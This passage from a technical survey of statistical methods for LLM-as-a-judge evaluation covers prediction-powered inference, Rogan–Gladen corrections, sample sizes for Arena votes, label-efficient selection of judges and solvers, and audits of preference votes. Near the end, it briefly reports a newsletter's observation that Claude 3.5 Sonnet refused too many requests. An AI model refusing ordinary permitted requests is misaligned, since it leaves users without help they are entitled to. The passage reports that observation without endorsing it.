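Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that no method using the same labels and verdicts is more precise than PPI++. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. To improve on PPI++, a team needs a better judge, more information about each item, or a better choice of which items to label.

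### How much a judge can save

The variance of PPI++ can also be written as

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ²n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited verdicts, the judge saves a share ρ² of the human labels. When two solvers are about equal, and the judge is right with probability q on both sides, ρ is close to 2q − 1. A judge that is right 70% of the time therefore saves about 16% of the labels, one that is right 80% of the time saves 36%, and one that is right 90% of the time saves 64%.

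Extra judge verdicts soon add little precision. In the example, raising the number of judge-only comparisons from 900 to infinity would raise the equivalent number of human labels only from 117 to 119. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same on a test of search results. With 30 human labels and 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, the standard error of a measure of search quality fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same reduction as 18 more human labels would give. Judging the 60,000 queries cost $946, but 3,000 gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

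High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. A judge that always picks the usual winner can match most votes, but its verdicts never vary, so they give no information about whether the labelled sample happened to be unrepresentative.

Noise in the votes also limits the saving. If two voters agree on a share g of items and vote independently, then for evenly matched solvers no judge can save more than a share 2g − 1 of the labels, even if it predicts exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. MT-Bench voters agree 81% of the time, which allows a saving of up to 62%. For recent Arena votes, Lushtaku and colleagues' relabelling gives a rough agreement of 60%, which allows at most 20%.

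Judges can save more human labeling when each item has one correct label. If 30% of a solver's solutions were flawed and a judge did as well as o1-mini on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, 100 human labels and 900 judge verdicts would give an estimate as precise as about 340 human labels alone. But human labels cost the most on olympiad proofs, where judges are much less reliable.

### The choice of labelled items

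PPI and PPI++ need the labelled items to be a random sample of the items the team wants to know about. Suppose the team labels comparisons from an earlier month, when A's win rate was 65%, but the rate is now 55%. An estimate from the human labels alone would be ten points too high on average. Plain PPI would be six points too high and PPI++ almost nine, because PPI++ relies more on the human average.

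Rogan–Gladen would still be right on average in this case, given enough labels. It assumes that the judge's error rates, q₁ and q₀, are the same on labelled and unlabelled items, but allows the mix of wins and losses to differ. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, pointing out that teams often label a calibration set once and reuse it while the solvers and questions change.

The error rates may change too. For example, Rogan–Gladen could correct for ProcessBench's even split between right and wrong final answers, but not for the removal of solutions on which annotators disagreed. A judge probably makes more mistakes on such solutions, so error rates measured on ProcessBench would understate its errors on a solver's full output, and both kinds of correction would be wrong.

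A judge's error rates may also differ between solvers. This matters because the main attraction of Rogan–Gladen is that a team could measure the error rates once and then evaluate new solvers without further human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key, by comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of Mistral Large, one of the two judges, put it 13 points behind. Fiedler then estimated Mistral Large's error rates on one model and applied them to both. This correction increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

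This happened because Mistral Large was much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each solver and the difference between solvers before trusting any corrected comparison. This requires some human labels for every solver, which removes part of the expected saving.

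*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) combines 23,284 human votes from Arena with about 188,000 verdicts from ten judges on 20 models. It holds back all the human votes on one model at a time, learns the judges' biases from the other 19 models, and estimates the held-out model's score from the judges' verdicts alone. The method models how bias varies instead of treating it as constant, but it works only if the new model's answers resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the judges.

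### Tests on real votes

To test a correction, researchers take a set of votes, hide most of them, and estimate a win rate from the remaining votes and a judge's verdicts. They then compare the estimate with the win rate from all the votes, and repeat the test with many random splits.

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on six models from the 2023 Arena data, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and averaged the results over 100 splits. Win rates computed from the raw verdicts were biased for all six models, and the correction removed most of the bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

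They also worked out when Rogan–Gladen beats counting the human votes alone. Even with unlimited verdicts and evenly matched solvers, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on newer votes from the 140k release. They chose three frequent match-ups for Claude Opus 4, against Gemini 2.5 Flash (493 votes), Gemini 2.5 Pro (414) and Qwen3-235B (494). Claude's win rates were close to even, at 52.3%, 49.6% and 45.1%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers revealed 10% of the votes in a match-up (41 to 49 votes) and computed 90% confidence intervals.

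| Method | Intervals that contained the true win rate | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge average | From 0% to nearly all | Not comparable |
| PPI | Slightly more than 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

The raw average failed completely in three of the six combinations of judge and match-up. It did well with GPT-5.2 on the Gemini 2.5 Pro match-up, where the judge's errors happened to cancel. Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true value because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. On the Qwen3-235B match-up, both judges had a J of only about 0.14, so λ was around 7.

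The results support PPI++ over the other corrections, but they do not show that adding judge labels improved on using the human votes alone. A textbook 90% interval from just the 41 to 49 human votes is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. In large samples, PPI++ intervals should be no wider than the textbook ones, so the extra width here may come from estimating so many quantities from so few votes.

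Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the saving directly. They used *control variates*, an older name for essentially the PPI++ formula, and computed ρ² for each pair of models with enough votes, which gave 121 pairs in the 33,000 Arena votes from 2023 and 14 in MT-Bench. They also fine-tuned two reward models on the votes, each time leaving out one of the models to be evaluated so that the judge had never seen its answers.

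| Judge | Average saving on Arena | Average saving on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Combined with GPT-4's judgments, 88 Arena votes were about as informative as 100 votes alone. In repeated sampling, the actual reduction in error closely matched the predicted reduction, so a team can use a small pilot sample to estimate how many human labels a judge will save.

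A 12% saving seems low for a judge that agreed with more than 80% of untied votes in the same period, but this is partly because Zhou and colleagues kept the ties. They also looked at one pair of models at a time, and when one model is much stronger, it is hard to predict which votes the weaker one will win. Fine-tuning on Arena votes probably helped by teaching the reward models what Arena visitors prefer, but it requires thousands of existing votes on other models.

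Xu and Sun used GPT-5.2's verdicts to estimate the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview in the 55k release. They drew 100 to 500 comparisons with human votes and another 1,000 or 2,000 with only the judge's verdict, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of sample sizes. PPI++ improved only marginally on the human votes alone. The judge's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.18 with visitors' votes, so they can reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 3%. By the variance formula, plain PPI would have had a variance at least 50% larger than that of the estimate from human votes alone.

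Xu and Sun's own method, *filtered prediction-powered inference*, uses the judge only where it is likely to help. A simple classifier reads the prompt and both answers and predicts whether the judge will agree with the voter. Where it predicts disagreement, the method replaces the judge's verdict with zero in both the labelled and unlabelled groups, so the bracket in the general formula still averages zero. Suppose a judge matches voters on coding questions but usually picks the opposite answer on jokes. Its overall correlation with voters could be close to zero, and PPI++ would then give its verdicts almost no weight, while the filtered method could still use those on code. In Xu and Sun's tests, the filtered method had a clearly lower error than the other methods at every sample size. However, the classifier has to learn from human votes, which a team starting without any would have to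 buy.

Rankings need more labels than single win rates. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Bradley–Terry scores for the 20 most compared models in an Arena dataset, with the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge. With 500 human labels, PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by only 0.4%. With 2,000, the tuned methods reduced it by 10%, equivalent to having 11% more human labels. On MT-Bench, with six models and GPT-4 as judge, using PPI++ was equivalent to having 7% to 10% more human labels. Plain PPI did worse there than the human labels alone at every sample size.

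### How many votes a comparison needs

Savings of this size matter less than the number of votes that a close comparison requires. To detect that a solver's win rate differs from 50% by δ, a team needs about

(z₁ + z₂)²/(4δ²)

untied votes. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. If the lead is half as large, the team needs four times as many votes.

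| True win rate | Lead on the Arena scale | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 points | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 147 points | 50 | 66 |

In the worked example, 100 human votes would detect A's lead only 17% of the time. Adding the 70% judge with PPI++ would raise this to 19%. With unlimited verdicts from that judge, the team would need about 660 human votes for 80% power, compared with 780 without the judge. A 90% judge would reduce that to about 280.

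Few pairs of models have that many votes. The 140k release averages about 93 per pair, and even the frequent match-ups that Chen and colleagues chose had fewer than 500. Arena's leaderboard can separate closer models than these counts alone would allow, because Bradley–Terry scores also use each model's results against other opponents.

Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined how often this problem arises. Of 34 pairs with at least 200 untied Arena votes, six had win rates within ten points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect with 90% power. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were equally close, with a median distance of 3.7 points. They would need almost 1,900 votes each, but MT-Bench has about 220 per pair. These estimates are low because they leave out ties, which are most common when the models are close.

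Most of the Arena pairs were easy to separate. The median lead was 32 points, which 26 votes are enough to detect. But developers usually want to compare a model with its slightly improved successor, and such pairs are more likely to be close. An inconclusive vote between two versions is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

Wilson Lee proves that concentrating votes on the most revealing kinds of prompt cannot help much when every kind is about equally informative, as is mostly the case on Arena. If a few kinds of prompt show most of the difference between models, a team can find them with a small first round of votes and concentrate the rest there. Changing the questions has more effect. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench, so MT-Bench's fixed questions gave more consistent results per vote.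 However, a win on those 80 chosen questions may not carry over to what users ask.

Wilson Lee also advises teams to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and use the observed lead to calculate how many more they need. In the paper's example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies a total of 731. But a pilot of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 70%, which would take 66 votes to detect, or 50%, a tie that no number of votes would break. Teams can therefore use a pilot to identify an easy comparison, but not to reliably estimate how many votes a hard one needs.

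These calculations assume that the team fixes the number of votes in advance. If it keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look significant, false alarms become more common. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid however often the team checks. Choosing which items to label as the data arrived, the method needed about 870 human labels on Arena data for an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best earlier method.

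### What the corrected estimate measures

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, so they recover the average label that people would have given across all items, including their mistakes. Suppose A wins 55% of votes but would win 60% if voters checked the facts. A judge that checked every fact and reported 60% would appear biased by five points, and the correction would move the estimate back towards 55%.

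A narrower confidence interval does not make the labels better. When Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's crowd with experts, GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles according to the crowd and 89.4% according to the first expert. With enough labels, the PPI++ estimate would approach 81.2% if the calibration set came from the crowd and 89.4% if it came from that expert, even with the same judge and the same answers. The team therefore has to decide whose opinion to estimate before collecting the 100 labels.

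## Experiments that hide most labels to test budgeted selection of judges and solvers

A team with a budget for 100 human labels might learn more by labelling the items on which its candidate models disagree than by picking items at random. To test whether such a rule saves labels, researchers usually run a *replay experiment*. They hide the labels in an archive, as in the tests of prediction-powered inference, but let the method choose which ones to reveal. When the budget runs out, they compare the model the method selects with the one that the complete archive supports.

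For example, suppose an archive shows that one of three solvers is the best. Researchers draw 1,000 random subsets of the archive and run the method on each. If the method identifies the best solver in 90% of runs after 50 labels, and random labelling needs 120 labels to do as well, the method needs 58% fewer labels.

Vote archives suit this design because they are large and public. Researchers can also run judges on the whole archive once, store the verdicts, and repeat the experiment hundreds of times without paying for anything new. But the experiment can only reveal labels that already exist, so on Arena data a method cannot get a second vote on the same comparison or a vote on a different pair of answers to the same prompt.

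### Choosing which comparisons a judge sees

Some of a judge's verdicts reveal more about human preferences than others. Suppose a judge tends to pick helpful answers, as people do, but is also biased toward long ones. If the more helpful answer is the longer one in every comparison, the verdicts don't show how much each quality counted.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* turns this idea into a selection rule. In the simplest case, X is the difference between two answers in a quality that people care about, and W is the difference in something that sways only the judge. A person prefers the first answer with probability σ(θX) and the judge with probability σ(θX + aW), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The goal is to learn θ, the strength of the human preference. If all the comparisons carry equal weight, the judge's verdicts provide information about θ in proportion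 to

ΣX² − (ΣXW)²/ΣW².

Two comparisons with X = 1 and W = 1 score 2 − 4/2 = 0, so on their own they give no information about θ. If the more helpful answer is shorter in one of them (X = 1, W = −1), the score is 2 − 0 = 2. Without the subtracted term, both sets would score 2. The full rule also prioritises reducing errors in θ that would change the behaviour of a model trained on the learned preferences.

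The replay used 49,635 Arena comparisons and 17 judges. Budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts, with 15 random splits of the data for each combination. The human labels were a separate sample, and the rules differed only in which comparisons they sent to the judge. In the table, regret measures how much a model trained on the learned preferences would differ from one trained on a reference model of human preferences.

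| Labels added to the starting model | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human labels and the judge's verdicts on the most uncertain comparisons | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human labels and the judge's verdicts on random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| As above, with comparisons chosen for information but no adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
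| As above, with the adjustment for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Adjusting for the judge's bias cut regret by 29% and helped in 14 of the 15 splits. But the adjusted rule predicted 0.05 percentage points more votes correctly than random choice, or one extra vote in 2,000. The learned preference model has just two features, which probably keeps its accuracy low whichever rule supplies the data. Regret is an indirect measure because the reference is a model fitted to other Arena votes.

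Requesting labels for the most uncertain comparisons, a popular strategy, did much worse here than choosing comparisons at random. Many of the uncertain comparisons may be between nearly equivalent answers, and a preference between two such answers is weak evidence of what people value.

The stated budgets also exclude the 8,575 earlier comparisons, each with a human vote and a judge's verdict, that the study used to learn what sways each judge. That is about 17 times its largest human budget. In its simulations, the adjusted rule did worse than the unadjusted one when this earlier sample was small, and did better only once it was about twice the size of the new sample. So the method suits a team that already has thousands of votes and wants to add to them.

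### Recalibrating a judge

A team can also spend a few labels on correcting a judge's verdicts after the fact. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and judges respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge stretches or distorts it:

Z(judge) = βZ(human) + γX.

Here β is the stretch, and X contains features that people and judges may weigh differently, such as length. The researchers convert the judge's probabilities for each possible verdict into a score Z(judge), then use human labels to fit β, γ and the cut-offs between "first answer", "tie" and "second answer". When labels are scarce, they set γ to zero, which leaves only β and the two cut-offs to estimate for Arena votes.

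When there are two possible verdicts and no lean towards either, a judge that is 90% sure gives odds of 9 to 1. If β is 2, the corrected odds are the square root of that, 3 to 1, so the corrected confidence is 75%.

Maia Polo and colleagues used 5,000 conversations from Arena and 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, where people score answers from 1 to 5. They set aside a fifth of each for testing and revealed between 20 and 320 of the remaining labels. Averaged over six judges, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, the corrected verdicts matched people's judgments more often than the raw verdicts did and came with more realistic probabilities. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

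On Arena, an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities did about as well as the new method. This suggests that most of the gain there comes from rescaling the probabilities, whichever formula is used. Rescaling can correct overconfidence, too few ties or a bias towards the first answer. But it treats any two comparisons with the same judge probabilities identically, so it can't add a distinction that the judge missed.

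The term γX can separate such comparisons, but estimating it takes more labels. On Arena, Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six judges weighted length and creativity less than visitors did, and bold text more. Many developers correct judges for favoring long answers too much. If visitors favor them even more, that correction would move the judge further from the votes.

### Searching through judge settings

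Salinas and colleagues came closer to choosing among judges when they searched 4,480 judge configurations in three rounds. Every configuration judged 400 Arena comparisons in the first round, the best 1,200 configurations judged 1,200 comparisons in the second, and the best 400 of those judged all 3,548 in the third. The ranking took into account both agreement with voters and cost. The search needed about 4.7 million verdicts, compared with 15.9 million for testing every configuration in full.

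The top score among thousands of candidates is partly luck, so the researchers tested the winners on 3,000 fresh votes. Their best large judge matched 49% of these votes with ties counted, at 48 cents per thousand verdicts. The judge set-up from the Arena-Hard benchmark, run on GPT-4o mini, matched 50% at $1.20 per thousand. Always picking the longer answer matched 42%.

The winning configurations tended to score each answer from 0 to 10 and average the results over both orders. Asking the judge to explain itself or to answer the question first lowered agreement. Answering first had helped GPT-4 in the 2023 arithmetic test, but most Arena prompts have no single right answer for the judge to work out.

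This search reduces the number of judge verdicts but not the number of human labels, since it had all 3,548 votes available from the start. Even the first round needs 400 votes. With 100, each configuration's agreement rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the search could discard hopeless configurations but not choose among good ones.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

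Even a well-chosen judge makes mistakes, and a team would like to send those items to people. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find them without any human labels, using only the behaviour of a panel of judges. They model the log-odds that judge j gives to answer A on item i under condition c as

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise.

The term qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on that item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows it, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards A. When the researchers swap the answers or change the instructions, δ_c is the shift across the whole panel, and κⱼ_c is the judge's own additional shift.

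Three warning signs come out of this model. The panel's preference may be close to even, a judge's confidence may be uncertain or clash with what the other judges' verdicts predict, or the verdicts may move a lot when the conditions change. Ba and colleagues convert each sign into a percentile z between 0 and 1 and combine them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

An item with percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 has a risk of 0.79. In one Arena comparison, every judge chose answer A, although the visitor had voted for B. The judges' probabilities shifted so much when the answer order changed that the risk was 0.97.

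To test the score, the researchers ranked held-out items by risk and only then compared the panel's majority verdicts with the labels. The verdicts' error rate on the higher-risk half can be calculated from their error rates on all items and on the lower-risk half.

| Archive | Source of the labels | All items | Lowest-risk half | Highest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | 34% | 20% | 49% |
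| HaluEval, on made-up facts | Known answers | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| MMLU, on exam questions | Answer key | 23% | 6% | 40% |

The score works, but on Arena it didn't do much better than the best simpler measure of the panel's uncertainty, which gave a 22% error rate in the lowest-risk half. In the highest-risk half of Arena, the panel did about as well as chance. Either the judges can't predict which answer visitors prefer, or visitors are evenly split, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The score separated low-risk from high-risk cases much more sharply on MMLU, where each question has a right answer. This is consistent with many of the Arena "errors" being differences in taste.

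If people are evenly split on a comparison, paying for one more vote yields a nearly random label. A team that labels only risky items also no longer has a random sample, so it has to reweight the labels to use prediction-powered inference.

### Choosing a solver by labelling disagreements

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* presents Select-LLM, a method for finding the best solver for a task. The team has a pool of questions and every solver's answers to them. A label is a reference answer, which costs money because a person has to write or check it. Select-LLM proceeds as follows:

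1. Give every solver the same probability of being the best.
2. Find the question on which the solvers most likely to be the best give the least similar answers.
3. Buy the reference answer for that question.
4. Raise the probability of solvers whose answers resemble the reference, and repeat until the budget runs out.

For step 2, the method picks the question with the smallest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(j, k),

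where Pⱼ is the current probability that solver j is the best and s(j, k) is the similarity between the answers of solvers j and k. This sum is the chance that two solvers drawn according to those probabilities agree, if similarity is simply 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In step 4, it multiplies each probability by e^(s/τ), where s is now the similarity to the reference, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A small τ makes each label count for more. The method sets τ without buying labels, by rehearsing the selection with the solvers' similarity to one another in place of the true scores.

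Suppose three solvers, A, B and C, answer two questions. Based on earlier labels, A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best, and C has a 10% chance. On question 1, A and B give the same answer and C differs. On question 2, A and C give the same answer and B differs.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | A and B | A and C |
| Value of the sum | 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82 | 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 |

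On both questions, one solver disagrees with the other two, but Select-LLM chooses question 2 because the two favourites, A and B, answer it differently. Suppose the reference answer matches B's, and τ is 1. B's weight becomes 0.45 × 2.718, or 1.22, while A's stays at 0.45 and C's at 0.10. After rescaling, B has a 69% chance, A has 25% and C has 6%. If the team had labelled question 1 instead and the reference had matched A and B, those two would still be tied, at 48% each.

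Ideally, Select-LLM would choose the question whose reference answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most, but that would require averaging over every answer a person might write. Its formula approximates this with the differences between the solvers' answers. This could waste labels when two solvers give the same correct answer in different words, since a similarity measure based on wording would count that as a disagreement.

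The replay covered 156 solvers and 23 datasets, including summarisation, translation and mathematics. For each dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 random pools, mostly of 500 or 1,000 questions, and compared Select-LLM with five other rules. On every dataset, Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the best of these rules to identify the top solver with certainty. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian–English translation to 81.8% on XSum, a set of news summaries.

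These savings apply to finding the best solver in all 1,000 runs, which takes many labels. The advantage is less clear with small budgets. On six datasets, a simpler rule that labels the questions with the least agreement did better for up to the first 16% of the pool. In a pool of 500 questions, that is 80 labels, which may be a team's entire budget.

Stopping early can also be risky. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, at the point where Select-LLM found the best solver in 70% of runs, the solver chosen in the worst 5% of runs scored at least 14.4% below the best. The equivalent figure for the other rules was 2.0% to 2.6%.

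### Questions that arrive one at a time

Select-LLM needs the whole pool of questions in advance. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a stream, where a team must decide whether to label each question as it arrives. Its method, Online LLM Picker, treats each solver's answer in turn as the reference and calculates how much the solvers' scores would then vary. It multiplies the largest of these variances by a measure of the remaining uncertainty about which solver is best. The product is the probability of requesting a label, subject to a minimum that usually shrinks over time.

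The method is more likely to label some questions than others. To correct for this, it divides each solver's error on a labelled question by the probability that it would label that question. A question with a 20% chance of being labelled therefore counts five times, to represent similar questions that the method skipped.

Turrin and colleagues replayed ten datasets with more than 130 solvers, and their method identified the top solver with up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best rival rule. Savings were smaller, and sometimes negative, when a nearly-best solver was good enough, because random or simple rules can find a decent solver quickly. When any solver within 2.5% of the best was acceptable, the method needed 20% more labels on one reading-comprehension dataset and 28% more on a set of calculus problems. On grammar correction, it saved almost nothing at any tolerance.

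### From reference answers to votes and step labels

Both methods score solvers by comparing their answers with reference answers. Neither replay uses human votes or step labels. One of the ten datasets in the streaming study is called MT-Bench, but Turrin and colleagues scored its answers by similarity to reference text.

A vote gives less information for choosing a solver than a reference answer does. With 20 solvers, one reference answer is enough to score all 20, while one vote compares only one of the 190 pairs. To use votes, Select-LLM would need a new update rule and would have to choose a pair of solvers along with each question.

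Choosing a judge fits the same scheme more easily, with judges in place of solvers and their verdicts in place of answers. One vote shows which candidate judges picked the voter's preferred answer, and one step-level label shows which of them found the first error.

In a hypothetical example, two judges match voters on 68% and 65% of comparisons and give different verdicts on 25% of them. Where they give the same verdict, a vote doesn't help determine which judge is better. Detecting the three-point difference with 80% power takes about 2,200 votes on random comparisons, but only about 540 if people vote just on the comparisons where the judges differ. Even on those comparisons, the better judge matches only 56% of votes. After 25 such votes, it would be ahead about 73% of the time, so a method that treated each vote as certain could easily choose the wrong judge.

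Step labels depend less on taste than preference votes do, so each one should give stronger evidence about a judge's accuracy. A replay on ProcessBench would need the stored verdicts of many judges on its 3,400 solutions, as well as information that the published labels don't provide.

The most important is a record of the solutions that the researchers discarded because annotators could not agree. In real use, a rule that selects solutions on which judges disagree would probably pick many of these, and the team would pay for several expert readings of each and get no label. A replay on the published solutions excludes them, so it would overstate the savings.

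The experiments should also measure the budget in annotator time instead of labels. To confirm that step 8 is the first error, an annotator has to check every step before it, so a late error takes longer to label than an early one, and an annotator has to read an error-free solution in full. A rule that selects long, disputed solutions could therefore take more hours even if it uses fewer labels.

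The labelled set needs enough flawed and enough sound solutions, because the ProcessBench score combines a judge's accuracy on each kind. If a selection rule picked 80 flawed solutions and 20 sound ones, and a judge was right on 80% of the sound ones, the margin of error on that 80% would be nearly 18 points.

### Choosing a small team of models

Some organisations run several models on each task and keep the best output. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing which models to include is much easier with right-or-wrong labels than with pairwise preferences.

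With right-or-wrong labels, a team's value is the share of tasks that at least one member gets right. Adding a model raises this share by the fraction of tasks the team fails, multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the new model solves. If the team solves 70% of tasks and a candidate solves 40% of the rest, the candidate adds 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The method therefore tests candidates only on tasks the team fails, and drops weak candidates early. Adding the most useful model each time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage, minus a small sampling error.

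Pairwise preferences can form a cycle. Suppose people rank three models in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. Teams of models can form cycles too. Neoh and colleagues therefore measure a team by its lowest win rate against any single model outside it.

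Building a team one model at a time is unreliable under this measure. Suppose the models rank Y, A, X, B from best to worst on half of the tasks and X, B, Y, A on the other half. A alone scores 0 because Y always beats it, and B alone scores 0 because X always beats it. Together they score 0.5, because the team beats X on half of the tasks and Y on the other half. The guarantee for right-or-wrong labels depends on each model adding less as the team grows, but here B adds nothing by itself and 0.5 once A is on the team.

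Neoh and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each rival a fixed weight, which restores the diminishing gains, and then adjusting the weights. Their guarantee applies to a random choice among several teams, or to one larger team, but not to a single team of the intended size.

Pairwise comparison also requires more labels. Checking 20 models' answers to a task takes 20 right-or-wrong labels, but ranking them completely can require at least 62 comparisons. An Arena archive could not supply these comparisons because each prompt has answers from only two models. For their pairwise replay, Neoh and colleagues instead converted scores on LiveBench, a benchmark with known answers, into rankings, so the experiment includes no human votes.

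In their replays, teams of the individually strongest models often did badly because those models succeeded on largely the same tasks. On a set of multilingual questions, removing the five strongest candidates from the pool improved the teams chosen by individual strength. A leaderboard based on votes doesn't show this overlap because it ranks models one by one. The approach assumes that the user can recognise the best output. As Neoh and colleagues point out, a scientist who receives one correct hypothesis and several plausible wrong ones may still be misled.

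### Treating the archive as the truth

A replay counts a method as successful if it reaches the same result as the full archive, even if wrong labels produced that result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A judge that is right on every item scores 90%, while a judge that is right on the 900 correctly labelled items but repeats 95 of the annotators' 100 mistakes scores 99.5%. The replay gives full credit to a selection method that quickly picks the second judge and counts a method that picks the first as a failure.

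In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found that random rating errors did less damage than errors raters shared. They trained a model to predict preference scores from the ratings of ten judges, then corrupted some of the training labels. When 30% of the simulated raters gave scores that varied randomly around their true opinion, the model still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. It did much worse when raters distorted their scores in the same way, such as by avoiding very high and very low scores. A language model playing 14 characters produced the preference labels, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it in real annotators.

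One alternative is to treat every archived label as evidence about a hidden verdict. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each rater reports "first", "tie" or "second" for each possible hidden verdict, along with each judge's bias towards one position. The paper also proves that some information cannot be recovered. If people had to choose between two answers and 60% chose the first, there may have been no real ties, or half the people may have had no preference and the rest split 30 to 20. Both cases could produce the same archive. The paper's test on real data used eight raters, whereas Arena's archives rarely have more than one vote on the same comparison.

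Savings may not carry over to new models either. Select-LLM's savings ranged from 14.9% to 81.8% across archives, and they also depended heavily on the similarity measure. For finding a solver within 0.1% of the best on XSum, the saving was 85% with a measure of overlapping wording and 50% with one closer to meaning. Salinas and colleagues warn that their findings about prompts could change as judges gain new abilities such as reasoning. A stricter replay would tune the selection rule on older models' answers and test it only on models released later.

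## Audits of preference votes as a source of truth

Most tests of judges treat each recorded vote as the right answer. Since 2023, several research groups have examined how reliable these votes are by studying who votes, what voters reward, which errors they miss, and how model developers use the voting platform Arena. Arena has disputed some findings and changed its rules in response to others.

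### Length, formatting and tone

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked alongside much larger models on Chatbot Arena. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, compared its answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and noted that GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used the votes to estimate how much style contributes to a model's score.

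LMSYS added style to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where β is a model's strength, each z compares the two answers on one measure of style, and each γ is the weight that voters give to that measure. The four measures are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. For length, z is a rescaled version of (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two lengths in tokens, or word fragments. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for a lot if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and for very little if they have 500 and 520.

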